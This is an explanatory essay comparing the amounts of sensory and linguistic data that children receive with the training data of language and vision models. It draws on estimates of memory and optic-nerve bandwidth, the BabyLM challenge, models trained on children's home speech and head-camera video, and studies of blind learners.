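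*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates only the knowledge of language that a person holds in memory. For each part of a language, it subtracts a fluent speaker's remaining uncertainty from a learner's initial uncertainty to get the number of bits learned. The meanings of some 40,000 words account for about 12 million bits, or 300 bits a word, which is enough to tell each meaning from its neighbours. The sounds of the words add another 400,000 bits, their relative frequencies 80,000, and sentence structure only about 700.

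The total is about 12.5 million bits, but the plausible range runs from under 1 million to about 40 million because the figure for word meanings is very uncertain. Spread over 18 years, the central estimate is nearly 2,000 bits a day. Landauer's rate would allow roughly 60,000 to 115,000 bits in a waking day, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

Learning something can take far more data than storing what was learned, so we can't conclude that a machine could learn a language from 1.5 megabytes of data, or become an educated adult on 125 megabytes. Suppose we want to know how often a biased coin lands heads. After n flips, the typical error is about 1/(2√n), so getting within one percentage point takes about 2,500 flips, and the answer takes seven bits to write down. Getting within a tenth of a point takes 250,000 flips, a hundred times as many, but the answer still takes only ten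 bits.

Language seems to work in a similar way. The 100 million words a child hears by age twelve, at five characters a word and one bit a character, contain about 500 million bits. This is 40 times what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate a speaker learns about the language. Some of the remainder is still useful, because a child narrows down a word's meaning by hearing it in many sentences.

The memory figures set a minimum of 12.5 million bits for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the language. But that is tiny compared with any corpus in use, and it applies only to the kinds of knowledge the estimates cover. Landauer tested memory for passages and pictures. Neither those tests nor a count of word meanings would measure what a child has learned about walking across a wet floor.

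### One childhood, counted eight ways

The table applies each rate to the 200 million seconds a child is awake from birth to age twelve. The language row instead gives the knowledge of an adult speaker.

| Quantity | Bits a second | Total in bits | Total in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at the receptors of all the senses (Cruz y Celis) | 1.3 billion | 2.7 × 10^17 | 34 petabytes |
| Optic nerves at 10 bytes per fibre (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 | 4 petabytes |
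| Optic nerves at 1 byte per fibre (LeCun, 2026) | 16 million | 3.2 × 10^15 | 400 terabytes |
| Optic nerves at the rate of Koch and colleagues, less the overlap between the eyes | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | 300 terabytes |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | 250 gigabytes |
| Choices in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 250 megabytes |
| Lasting memories (Landauer, upper rate) | 2 | 4 × 10^8 | 50 megabytes |
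| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | – | 1.2 × 10^7 | 1.5 megabytes |

The total falls by eight orders of magnitude from the receptors to behaviour. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information, lies between the two. A child therefore gets 1,700 times as much data as a language model if we count at the receptors, but 80,000 times less if we count behaviour. Most of this range arises because the rows count different things, not because of measurement error. Only the rows for the optic nerves come close to what LeCun's argument needs, which is the data that reach the learner.

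### Redundancy

Even an exact count of the bits the optic nerve carries might be of little use for understanding learning. The writer Gwern Branwen and Steven Byrnes argue that this count is uninformative because visual input is very repetitive and because blind and deafblind people grow up with normal intelligence.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman put the first of these objections to LeCun, suggesting that language holds more knowledge per byte because it is already compressed. LeCun agreed that language may carry more information for its size, but argued that this makes it worse training material. Self-supervised learning, the method behind language models and LeCun's own video models, hides part of the data and trains a network to predict it from the rest. The network can predict the hidden part only as far as the rest contains information about it, so LeCun says it can find more structure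 in more redundant data.

Data can have a high information content without being useful to a learner. A stream of random digits has the highest possible information content, but nobody could learn anything from it except that it is random. Compressing a video as far as possible would hide the regularities that a learner needs to find.

But redundancy helps only while there is still something to learn from it. A child who watches cups fall off tables can learn that unsupported things fall, because the frames before the fall partly predict the frames after it. Once the child knows this, watching another hundred cups fall adds little. One commenter on Cruz y Celis's post made the same point about looking at a bedroom wall yet again, though each such look is included at the full rate in LeCun's sum.

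His preferred method also discards much of the input. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a network cannot predict a video pixel by pixel because many of the details are not in the earlier frames. In the podcast, he gives the example of a camera panning across a room, where nothing seen so far determines the texture of the carpet about to come into view. His networks therefore learn a simplified description of each scene and predict only that. On this account, the useful part of a child's visual input is what remains after removing both the details nobody could predict and the regularities the child already knows. Neither of LeCun's totals subtracts these. If doing so removed 99% of the bits, even the child's fiftyfold lead in the 2024 comparison would become a deficit.

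Zheng and Meister think very little would remain. They consider experiments in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. A perfectly adapted cortex would have learned log2(180/40), or about two bits. Other regularities in natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. The brain needs to learn them only once because they are nearly the same in every part of the visual field.

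This calculation has the same weakness as the one for language. Two bits are enough to describe the change to someone who already knows that the angle of the lines has changed. A learner without that knowledge would have to discover that lines and angles are useful ways to describe a scene, and the figure leaves out the information needed to do so. Zheng and Meister allow that unnoticed stimuli might shape the brain through a route that bypasses the limit of 10 bits a second, though they know of no convincing proposal for such a route.

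An infant's senses can deliver far more information than its memory keeps. According to LeCun, most babies have not learned at six months that every unsupported object falls, but by ten months they have. By then, about 24 terabytes have passed through a baby's optic nerves, assuming one byte per second per fibre. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the baby also learned a great deal else in those months, and nobody knows how much of the 24 terabytes went into learning each thing.

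### Blind and deafblind people

People who grow up without sight are the closest thing to an experiment on whether visual data are necessary. Estimates of how much sensory data they miss differ. Byrnes put vision's share at more than 99%, and it is about 97% in Cruz y Celis's sum, which counts signals at the receptors. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, which would mean a blind child misses only about half.

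There is strong evidence that blind people reason and speak as well as sighted people. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, followed young blind children and found that they learned language much as sighted children do, including words for seeing. One blind girl tapped a table lightly when told she could touch it but not "look" at it, and explored it with her hands when told she could look at it. Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked adults how similar verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" are in meaning, and the answers of people blind from birth closely matched those of sighted people.

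In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by how they look. The two groups agreed well about shape and texture but much less about colour. Early development can also be harder without sight. Dale and Sonksen (2002) studied young children with severe visual impairment. Among those who saw nothing or only light, a sizeable minority stalled or lost skills in their early years, while few of those with slightly more vision did. Sight apparently makes some early learning easier or safer, even though many people reach a normal adult level without it.

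The evidence from deafblind people is thinner. The most famous of them, Helen Keller, took a degree at Radcliffe College and became a prolific author, but could see and hear until the age of 19 months. On LeCun's assumptions about waking hours, and at one byte a second per fibre, Keller's optic nerves had by then carried about 46 terabytes, half as much as LeCun's text corpus. Someone who believes that early vision matters most could say that Keller had already received the important part. Still, the case shows that a person can later learn a language and a university curriculum almost entirely through touch, since Keller's teacher spelled words into Keller's hand.

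People who are deafblind from birth would make a better test, but they are rare, and common causes such as rubella during pregnancy or the genetic condition CHARGE syndrome often affect the brain as well. Many also go for years without a language they can perceive. When such a child develops slowly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing senses, the effects on the brain or the lack of language. Byrnes's claim that deafblind people are just as capable is therefore well supported for some people who lost both senses early in life, but it has barely been tested for people deafblind from birth.

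At least for understanding other minds, the content of the data a child receives seems to matter far more than the volume. Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether deaf children understood that another person can hold a false belief. Those whose deaf parents had signed with them from birth did as well as hearing children of the same age, but those with hearing parents, who usually meet a full language later, lagged behind. Both groups of deaf children could see, so their optic nerves presumably carried about the same amount of data. They differed in their access to language, which carries between 13 and 39 bits a second in Zheng and Meister's survey. A blind child who loses millions of bits a second but has access to language usually does well.

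Frontier AI Daily Digest (2026) reports LeCun as saying that people can live without sight and hearing but not without touch, smell, taste and the sense of where their limbs are. Blind and deafblind people have bodies and push, drop and climb on things like everyone else, so their success is not evidence that text alone would be enough. But LeCun's figure for the child's data in his comparison comes entirely from the optic nerve. If people can do without sight, that figure doesn't measure what a child needs.

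Byrnes also thinks a fair table would include blind and deafblind people, and would count both the images and the text that frontier models train on. For a child blind from birth, the optic-nerve rows drop to zero, and the remaining data from the other senses may be less than a hundredth of the usual total or about half of it. The estimates for touch and body position are much rougher than Koch's for the eye, so choosing between these figures is still mostly guesswork.

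## How many words children hear and what language models learn from as many

Words make up a tiny share of the bits that reach a child's brain, but children and language models both learn from them, so they allow the most direct comparison between the two. Nobody has a complete record of what was said around one child for years. Researchers record samples and scale them up instead. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, used such samples to set rough bounds:

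- In a home with a lot of talk, a child hears up to about 1 million words a month, which makes 60 million by age five and 240 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds at least 10 million a year. After 10 to 15 years of this, the total for a 20-year-old approaches 400 million.
- In a home with little talk, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and 24 million by age 20 without any reading.

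*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates how many words children hear, using recordings of 42 children that earlier researchers had transcribed by hand. The children heard an average of about 1,537 words an hour, or 561,000 a month at 12 waking hours a day. In recordings from four other projects, the hourly rate did not clearly change between 8 and 36 months of age. At 561,000 words a month, a child hears about 20 million words by age three and, if the rate stays the same, 81 million by age twelve.

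Some published figures are much higher. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) puts the total by age 13 between 100 million and 1 billion words. The top of that range can't be right for speech alone, because a child would have to hear almost 300 words a minute, without a pause, for 12 hours every day.

The 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4 come to about 25 trillion words. The table divides that by each of the human totals.

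| Person | Words so far | Model's words for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 4 million |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk | 60 million | 400,000 |
| Twelve-year-old, average | 81 million | 300,000 |
| 20-year-old, little talk and no reading | 24 million | 1 million |
| 20-year-old, a lot of talk and reading | 400 million | 60,000 |

In 2023 Frank estimated the data gap between children and language models at three to five orders of magnitude. The gap is now between nearly five and more than six and a half orders of magnitude, mainly because DeepSeek's corpus is 9 to 66 times as large as those in Frank's comparison.

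The first row may be the most informative. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. So the tenfold difference in words heard between quiet and talkative households may affect vocabulary and schooling, but it does not determine whether a child becomes generally intelligent.

### Models that get a human amount of text

If developers use trillions of words only because that many are available, a model might be able to learn from far fewer. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests whether one can. Entrants design a model and a training method, but may use only 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. At Frank's average rate, a child has heard 10 million words by 18 months and 100 million by about age 15.

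The BabyLM organisers supply a corpus, though entrants can build their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word version contains 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from other dialogue. Less than a third of it resembles what a toddler hears. Since 2025, entrants have had to stop training after ten passes through the data. Models had improved with more passes in 2024, but children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times.

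The 2026 round scored each model on nine tests, five of which show most clearly what a model has learned. The baseline in the table is a standard GPT-2 that the organisers trained on 10 million words. Its scores come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). The last column covers ten high-scoring entries on the public leaderboard of 8 September 2026, as reported in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

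| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Baseline | High-scoring entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical one of two similar sentences | 50% | 65% | 67–73% |
| EWoK | Prefer the statement that makes sense in a simple situation | 50% | 51% | – |
| COMPS | Work out that a made-up animal shares the properties of its kind | 50% | 52% | – |
| Entity Tracking | Pick what a box contains after several moves | 20% | 19% | 17–29% |
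| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 37.5% | 35% | 36–41% |

Models trained on 10 million words learn a fair amount of grammar but almost nothing about the world their training text describes. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 53% on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, which was enough for sixth place among 127 entries.

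Training on ten times as much text improves scores more on some tests than on others. The best BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 81% in May 2026, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best EWoK score was just under 60%, from another of the models in *Relational Attention*. In the 2025 round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of words. But they were well behind Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

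Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt, without further training. This is called in-context learning, and it is the ability that matters most for general intelligence. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to use it in the 2025 tests, but found that the models had too little data for it to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The lower figure is nearly 2 billion words, almost five times as many as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. A child who has heard 6 to 60 million words does something similar when learning a board game from a short explanation.

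The models are also poor at inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Askari and colleagues, who won an award at the 2025 BabyLM workshop, tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

### What has made models learn more from the same words

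The most reliable gains have come from changing the model or what it has to predict. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word, as GPT models do, and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a text. When the organisers retrained it in 2025 under the ten-pass limit, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track, while the best new entry reached 58.4. The winner of the smaller track, which hid the words its model found hardest to predict, scored 58.3, a point above the best version of GPT-BERT. Using more computation didn't clearly help in either track.

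Progress in 2026 was also slow. In September, Yang and colleagues' model led the smaller track by 0.45 points out of 100 over the best outside entry. An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind the model, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The system added short restatements of passages to the training text, hid more of the nearby words that give an answer away, and tried to keep later training from damaging what the model could already do. The model's winning average of 42.25 includes two measures of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners, on which even good models score close to zero, so the average is not the share of English that the model understands.

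Curriculum learning, which orders the training data from easy to hard (from nursery talk to encyclopedias, for example), is the most popular idea in the competition and one of the more disappointing. The winners in 2025 mostly used other methods, and Frank cites experiments in which sorting the text by the age of the child or by simplicity brought no improvement. A curriculum does sometimes help. In *Relational Attention*, one raised a model's score by 8.5 points on a supplement to BLiMP that includes questions and dialogue, but slightly lowered its score on BLiMP itself. Children may not get much of a curriculum either, since parents generally don't closely adjust their speech to what the child already knows.

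Feedback looks more promising. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who won a 2025 track for models that learn from a teacher, had a small GPT-2 write stories. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored each story from 0 to 3 on readability, coherence and creativity, and training adjusted the GPT-2 model's parameters to raise those scores. After training on 90 million words and writing 331,200 stories, the model scored higher than a version trained on 500 million words without feedback. The team concludes that the feedback stage, which used only 1 million words of input, was worth 410 million words of ordinary training text.

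That ratio overstates sample efficiency. The Llama model both trained and graded the student, and had itself learned from trillions of words. The million words also exclude the student's own stories, which at up to 100 tokens each could total 33 million tokens. Scores on most of the standard BabyLM tests hardly changed, although entity tracking rose from 30% to 33%. The method also required a model with enough prior training. One that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories but still scored close to zero.

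### Models trained on what particular children heard

The BabyLM corpus mixes children's conversation with books and films, but *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) uses only speech from children's homes. The data came from BabyView, a project in which children aged 6 to 36 months wore cameras and software transcribed the conversations. The 20 English-speaking families supplied between 1,000 and 725,000 tokens each, and 2.8 million in total. The team trained models on each family's data, on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT and repeated every run five times.

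These are the results for the larger GPT-2:

| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Shared properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in every column except word similarity, which measures how well the model agrees with people about which words are close in meaning, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. With more data, scores improve steadily on grammar, a little on word meaning, and not at all on world knowledge. Models trained on speech from families that talked similar amounts still differed by several points.

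A shortage of data explains part of this. Even if every token were a whole word, an average child would hear 2.8 million words in about five months, and we wouldn't expect a five-month-old to know much about the world. But volume is probably not the only problem, because the best BabyLM model trained on 100 million words of more varied text reached only 60% on the same kind of test. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home covers too little of the world, and that children may learn the rest from books and outings.

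They also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues, a set of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4. All four abilities improved with more of this data. These results are hard to compare with those from the home recordings, because even the largest set of recordings was smaller than the smallest set of synthetic dialogues, and because the dialogues may contain some of what GPT-4 learned from a vastly larger corpus.

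*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, October 2026) compared models trained on language from real homes with models trained on equal amounts of synthetic dialogue, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. The models trained on language from real homes generally did better on grammar, while those trained on synthetic dialogue often did better on word similarity.

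The same study tested how well a model trained on speech from one home predicts speech from another. Feng and Frank took 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and trained nine models per child. For all 16 children, the models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits a word, which means that the models gave the words that occurred about 1.7 times as much probability. About 95% of the advantage came from words that were not in the training data, which made up 6% of the words in the test. Many were probably names and other household vocabulary. On speech from six to twelve months later, the advantage was still 0.46 bits a word.

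Much of this doesn't require a neural network. A program that only counts which words tend to follow the previous four produced almost the same pattern of similarities between homes. It also predicted new speech better than GPT-2 until the training data reached at least 400,000 words, even after Feng and Frank had tuned GPT-2's training for small datasets.

To measure the effect of diversity, they kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Going from one child to 18 improved prediction of speech pooled from all the homes by about 0.36 bits a word. The main reason seems to be that a mixture more closely resembles the pooled test speech. Similarity to the test in word frequencies accounted for 93% of the variation between models, compared with 67% for the number of children. Grammar scores showed no clear trend, and a repeat with 250,000 words gave mixed results.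 Robot developers have reported broader benefits from diverse recordings, but with far more data.

How useful a word is for training depends on its source and on the test. Children are also, in a sense, trained on one household, but they have little trouble talking with people outside it.

### Children get faster at learning words

How much a learner gains from hearing a word may also depend on when they hear it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank's 2026 paper quantifies this observation.

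The data describe 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had filled in a checklist of words the child could say, at least three times each. Frank fitted a model in which each word j has a difficulty δ_j and each child has an ability θ that grows with age. The probability that the child says the word is

P = e^(θ − δ_j) / (1 + e^(θ − δ_j)).

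Ability at age t, in months, is

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H,

where ξ is how efficiently the child learns to begin with and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The acceleration exponent, κ, determines how quickly ability grows. Putting the two formulas together, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to t^κ.

If κ is 1, every word heard counts equally, and a child who is twice as old has twice the odds of saying a given word. If κ is above 1, later words count for more. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. At 24 months, the chance is 13% if κ is 1 and 78% if κ is 12.

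Across the five groups of children, the average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. Fixing κ at 1 made the model fit far worse. It could then account for the data only if children learned the words on the list at ages ranging from 5 months to 254 months, or 21 years.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured how quickly the model's predictions improved as the data grew. The exponent was about 1, both within a single training run and across 180 separate models trained on 0.5 to 24 million words. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining reducible error, however much the model had already read. The formula used for children was different, but applying the models' formula to two of the English-speaking groups still gave exponents of 8.2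 and 10.2.

An exponent this high is a problem for any estimate that counts all words equally. If a child hears words at a steady rate and κ is 12, the evidence built up by age t grows as t^12. Half of the evidence built up by 36 months then comes from the last two months, so the 1.1 million words a child hears in that time contribute as much to vocabulary as the 19 million before them.

Extrapolating from a toddler would therefore give far too high a requirement. If every word took a thousand exposures to learn, a word that occurs once in a million words would take a billion words, more than anyone hears by age 20. But the first 19 million words can't be left out of the count, because they may have made the later ones so useful. The data gap also compares words that are about equally useful to the model throughout training with words that become much more useful to the child over time.

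Whether a machine could get the same acceleration depends on what causes it in children. One possible cause is maturation. Memory and the speed at which children recognise words improve a great deal in the first three years, so an older child may get more out of each sentence because the brain has developed. Another is learning to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the whisk" can guess that the whisk is the object she can't name. More or better training might give a model this second kind of acceleration, but the first would require changing the model itself. Age and words heard rise together in Frank's data, so the fit can't separate their effects. In an earlier model by Mitchell and McMurray, known words made new ones easier to learn. This changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself create acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of learning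 to learn.

Both the child and the model measurements have limits. Parents report what a child says, so a child who becomes better at talking will seem to have learned more words. Frank's evidence is also a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed what children heard, and the exponent may not hold after 36 months. The language models were small and started from random parameters. A large model can use an invented word after seeing it once in a prompt, which looks much more like the preschooler and the ibex. Frank notes that models usually acquire this ability only after far more text than a child receives, so the result shows only that models of this kind did not speed up when trained on as many words as a child hears.

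### Whether the comparison is fair

Children and models rarely take the same tests. Psychologists give children simple tasks, often with toys and an adult to help, while developers give models exam questions. Frank raised this objection to the comparison in 2023, but also gave a good reason to think it can't explain the whole gap, which is that human adults pass most of the tests that models take. Even a very well-read 20-year-old has heard or read only about 400 million words, so a roughly 60,000-fold gap remains when adults and models answer the same questions. Models do know more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any one adult, and some of their extra text must have gone into learning these subjects.

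Children and language models also receive different input. When someone says "put it there" and points, a child sees what "it" is and where "there" is, but a transcript records neither. A child can also ask a question and get an answer. These differences may be why models learned so little about the world from the BabyView transcripts. Sight can't be the whole explanation, though, because blind children learn to talk and reason well.

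Attempts to train models on pictures as well as text have been inconclusive. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text with pictures beat the organisers' own models, and the 2025 track drew a single entry, which scored lower still. But the pictures were mostly captioned photographs from the web, and entrants had to use image data that the organisers had already processed, which is not much like a child watching someone cook while they talk about it.

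*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a different problem. When a model has only a child's amount of text, its behaviour depends heavily on its priors, meaning its architecture, starting parameters and training method. Nobody chose GPT-2's priors to match a child's, which evolution may have shaped for learning language. Feng and Frank's October study supports this on a small scale. They tried eight training recipes on 20 combinations of text, model and data size, and their original recipe was never the best. So if one of these models fails to learn that a dropped glass breaks, a learner with other priors might still learn it from the same text.

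## How much visual experience image models need

Emin Orhan of New York University studied how much video from a person's viewpoint an image model would need to watch to recognise objects as well as a person does. Nobody has recorded a whole childhood on video, so *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) extrapolates from shorter recordings. Orhan trained image models on growing amounts of video, fitted a line to their scores and extended it to human accuracy. The first version of the paper estimated that a model would need about a million years of video.

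### Extending a line from 54 days of video

Orhan combined five datasets into 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days. Half of it was films, and 500 hours came from SAYCam, a project in which three children wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Adults recorded the rest while they cooked or went about their day.

The experiment had four steps:

- A network trained on the video without any labels. In one method, temporal classification, Orhan cut the video into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and trained the network to tell which episode a frame came from.
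- The network then trained on 13 labelled photographs from each of 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures. Two people in an earlier experiment had the same number to consult.
- For each new photograph, the network made five guesses at the category. The two people had included the right one 88% and 95% of the time, so Orhan set human level at 90%.
- Orhan repeated the process with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video.

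The average score rose from 21% after 1.3 hours of video to 43% after 1,301 hours. A straight line through the results gains about 7 points for every tenfold increase in video. Going from 43% to 90% takes another 47 points, so if b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase, the requirement is

years = 0.148 × 10^(47/b),

where 0.148 is 1,301 hours expressed in years. The answer depends heavily on b:

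| Points gained per tenfold increase | Years of video needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 370 million |
| 6 | 10 million |
| 7 | 770,000 |
| 8 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 7,400 |

A change from 7 points to 6 would be hard to see on a graph of the results, but it makes the estimate 13 times as large. Orhan's own fit gives 900,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 200,000 to 6.7 million.

A later version of the paper added a second training method, DINO, which trains a network to produce the same output for two altered copies of a picture. DINO scored higher than temporal classification at every amount of video Orhan tried. But its lead was largest with the least video, so its scores rose more slowly, by about 4.6 points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, DINO would reach human level only after 1.4 billion years of video. It appears to need about 1,500 times as much video as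 temporal classification despite scoring higher in every comparison, which is a good reason not to take either estimate literally.

The number of labelled photographs matters just as much. With about twice as many, the estimate for temporal classification fell from 900,000 years to 6,400. When Orhan used all of ImageNet's labels to train a final layer on the finished network, the estimate fell to four years. This is the main reason Orhan calls the estimates sensitive to their assumptions. The 13 photographs were the network's only labelled examples, whereas the two people had seen dogs and chairs and heard their names all their lives. A fair comparison would give the network extra labels, but nobody knows how many.

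Most of Orhan's other caveats suggest that the models would need more visual experience than estimated. The films and the many different camera wearers made the video more varied than one person's life. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%.

### Larger models and sharper pictures

Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reached a very different answer. The new experiment used 4,971 hours of video, mostly from head cameras worn by adults. It also varied the size of the model, from 22 million to 633 million parameters, and the sharpness of the pictures. The models learned by filling in pictures with 80% of their area hidden. Orhan trained 78 of them and fitted

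accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃),

where n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters, r the number of pixels, and the a's and b's are constants. Because the brackets multiply, a larger model or a sharper picture also increases the gain from each extra hour of video.

The best model scored 60% with 13 labelled photographs per category and 71% with about twice as many. Orhan projected that these scores would rise to 83.5% and 93.6% if the video, parameters and pixels all increased fourfold, to 2.3 years of video, 2.5 billion parameters and pictures 952 pixels wide. This model would therefore reach human level only with the extra labels. With 13 photographs per category, each doubling of all three adds about 12 points, so reaching 90% would take a little over three years of video.

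Orhan also found that the smallest model, trained at the lowest image resolution, would still need between 1 million and 100 million years of video. The 2021 estimate was therefore about right for its own assumptions, and it showed that more video alone improves a small network very little.

A fourfold projection is much safer than the 2021 one, which extrapolated about six million times beyond the data. But the formula doesn't cap accuracy at 100%, and one more joint doubling at the same pace would take the 93.6% past that limit. Distorted pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes, are harder for the models. People identify 72% of them correctly. Orhan projects that a model with 25 times as much of everything, including 14 years of video, would reach 71% with the extra ImageNet labels but only 45% without them.

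### Learning words from 61 hours of one child's life

Children learn the names of things by hearing people talk while they look around, not from sets of labelled photographs. Much of that talk is about things they aren't looking at. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn words this way. They used 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age, which is about 1% of the child's waking time. The transcripts contain 37,500 utterances and 225,000 words. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At those rates, a child would hear 225,000 words in 12 to 41 days.

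The model has two networks, one that turns a video frame into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and images of balls end up with similar lists.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's videos, then checking whether it picked the frame that matched the word. It was right 62% of the time on 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 67%. When the team shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 27%, so the model had evidently learned from words and sights occurring together.

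The model did much worse on pictures unlike those in the child's home. It scored 35% on photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, while CLIP scored 99%. It also learned some wrong meanings. For example, it matched "hand" to sand because people mostly said the word while the child was playing with sand.

The model had help that a child doesn't get, since it read transcripts with the words already separated and went through the same recordings many times. But it saw only still frames, which probably makes verbs harder to learn, and it could not point at something or ask about it. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The result supports his claim for common nouns in familiar rooms, but much less for the same nouns elsewhere.

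### Larger head-camera collections

The test frames in the 2024 study came from the same videos as the training frames, so the model might have memorised particular scenes. Vong and Lake (2026) tested this in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, after software had transcribed all 500 hours of SAYCam. A model trained on the original videos with the new transcripts scored 56.9%. One trained only on other videos of the same child scored 57.1%, so memorised scenes can't explain the result.

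Training on all of this child's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in the original study, raised the score to 63.2%. The gain is modest, but the test seems to leave little room for a larger one, since CLIP scored 67%. The score on objects with white backgrounds was 36–37%, hardly better than in 2024, so more hours of video from the same home did little to help the model recognise things outside it.

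Models trained on recordings of the other two children also learned words. On a new test of 41 words, the best scores were 51%, 49% and 43% for the three children. Vong and Lake suspect that the child whose model scored lowest heard less talk about things in view, because the parents often discussed other matters. But the recordings behind the 49% score contained almost as few closely matched frames and utterances, so this can't be the whole reason.

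BabyView, the project behind the home transcripts in Feng and colleagues' language study, is larger still. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes it as the largest collection of everyday video from infants' head cameras. BabyView's speech is harder to use than its images because transcription produces about one error for every three words, according to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025).

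In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used only the pictures from 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life. Their model sees one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and it fills in the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the later frame show how they have moved. The patches supply some of what the first frame leaves out, which partly answers LeCun's objection to predicting pixels, that many details can't be known in advance.

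The trained model can do other tasks without labels or further training. To find the outline of a cup, for example, the researchers move one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the predicted picture move with it. The model outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, though not as well as the best. It was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. In short clips of a hand moving objects, it predicted what would happen next almost perfectly in most categories, such as when the hand moved an object that was supporting another.

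A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, or only 11 days at 12 waking hours a day, did about as well on most of these tasks. The learning method seems to have mattered more than the number of hours. V-JEPA 2, a video model of the kind LeCun favours, also did almost perfectly on the hand clips after its usual training on other video, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView.

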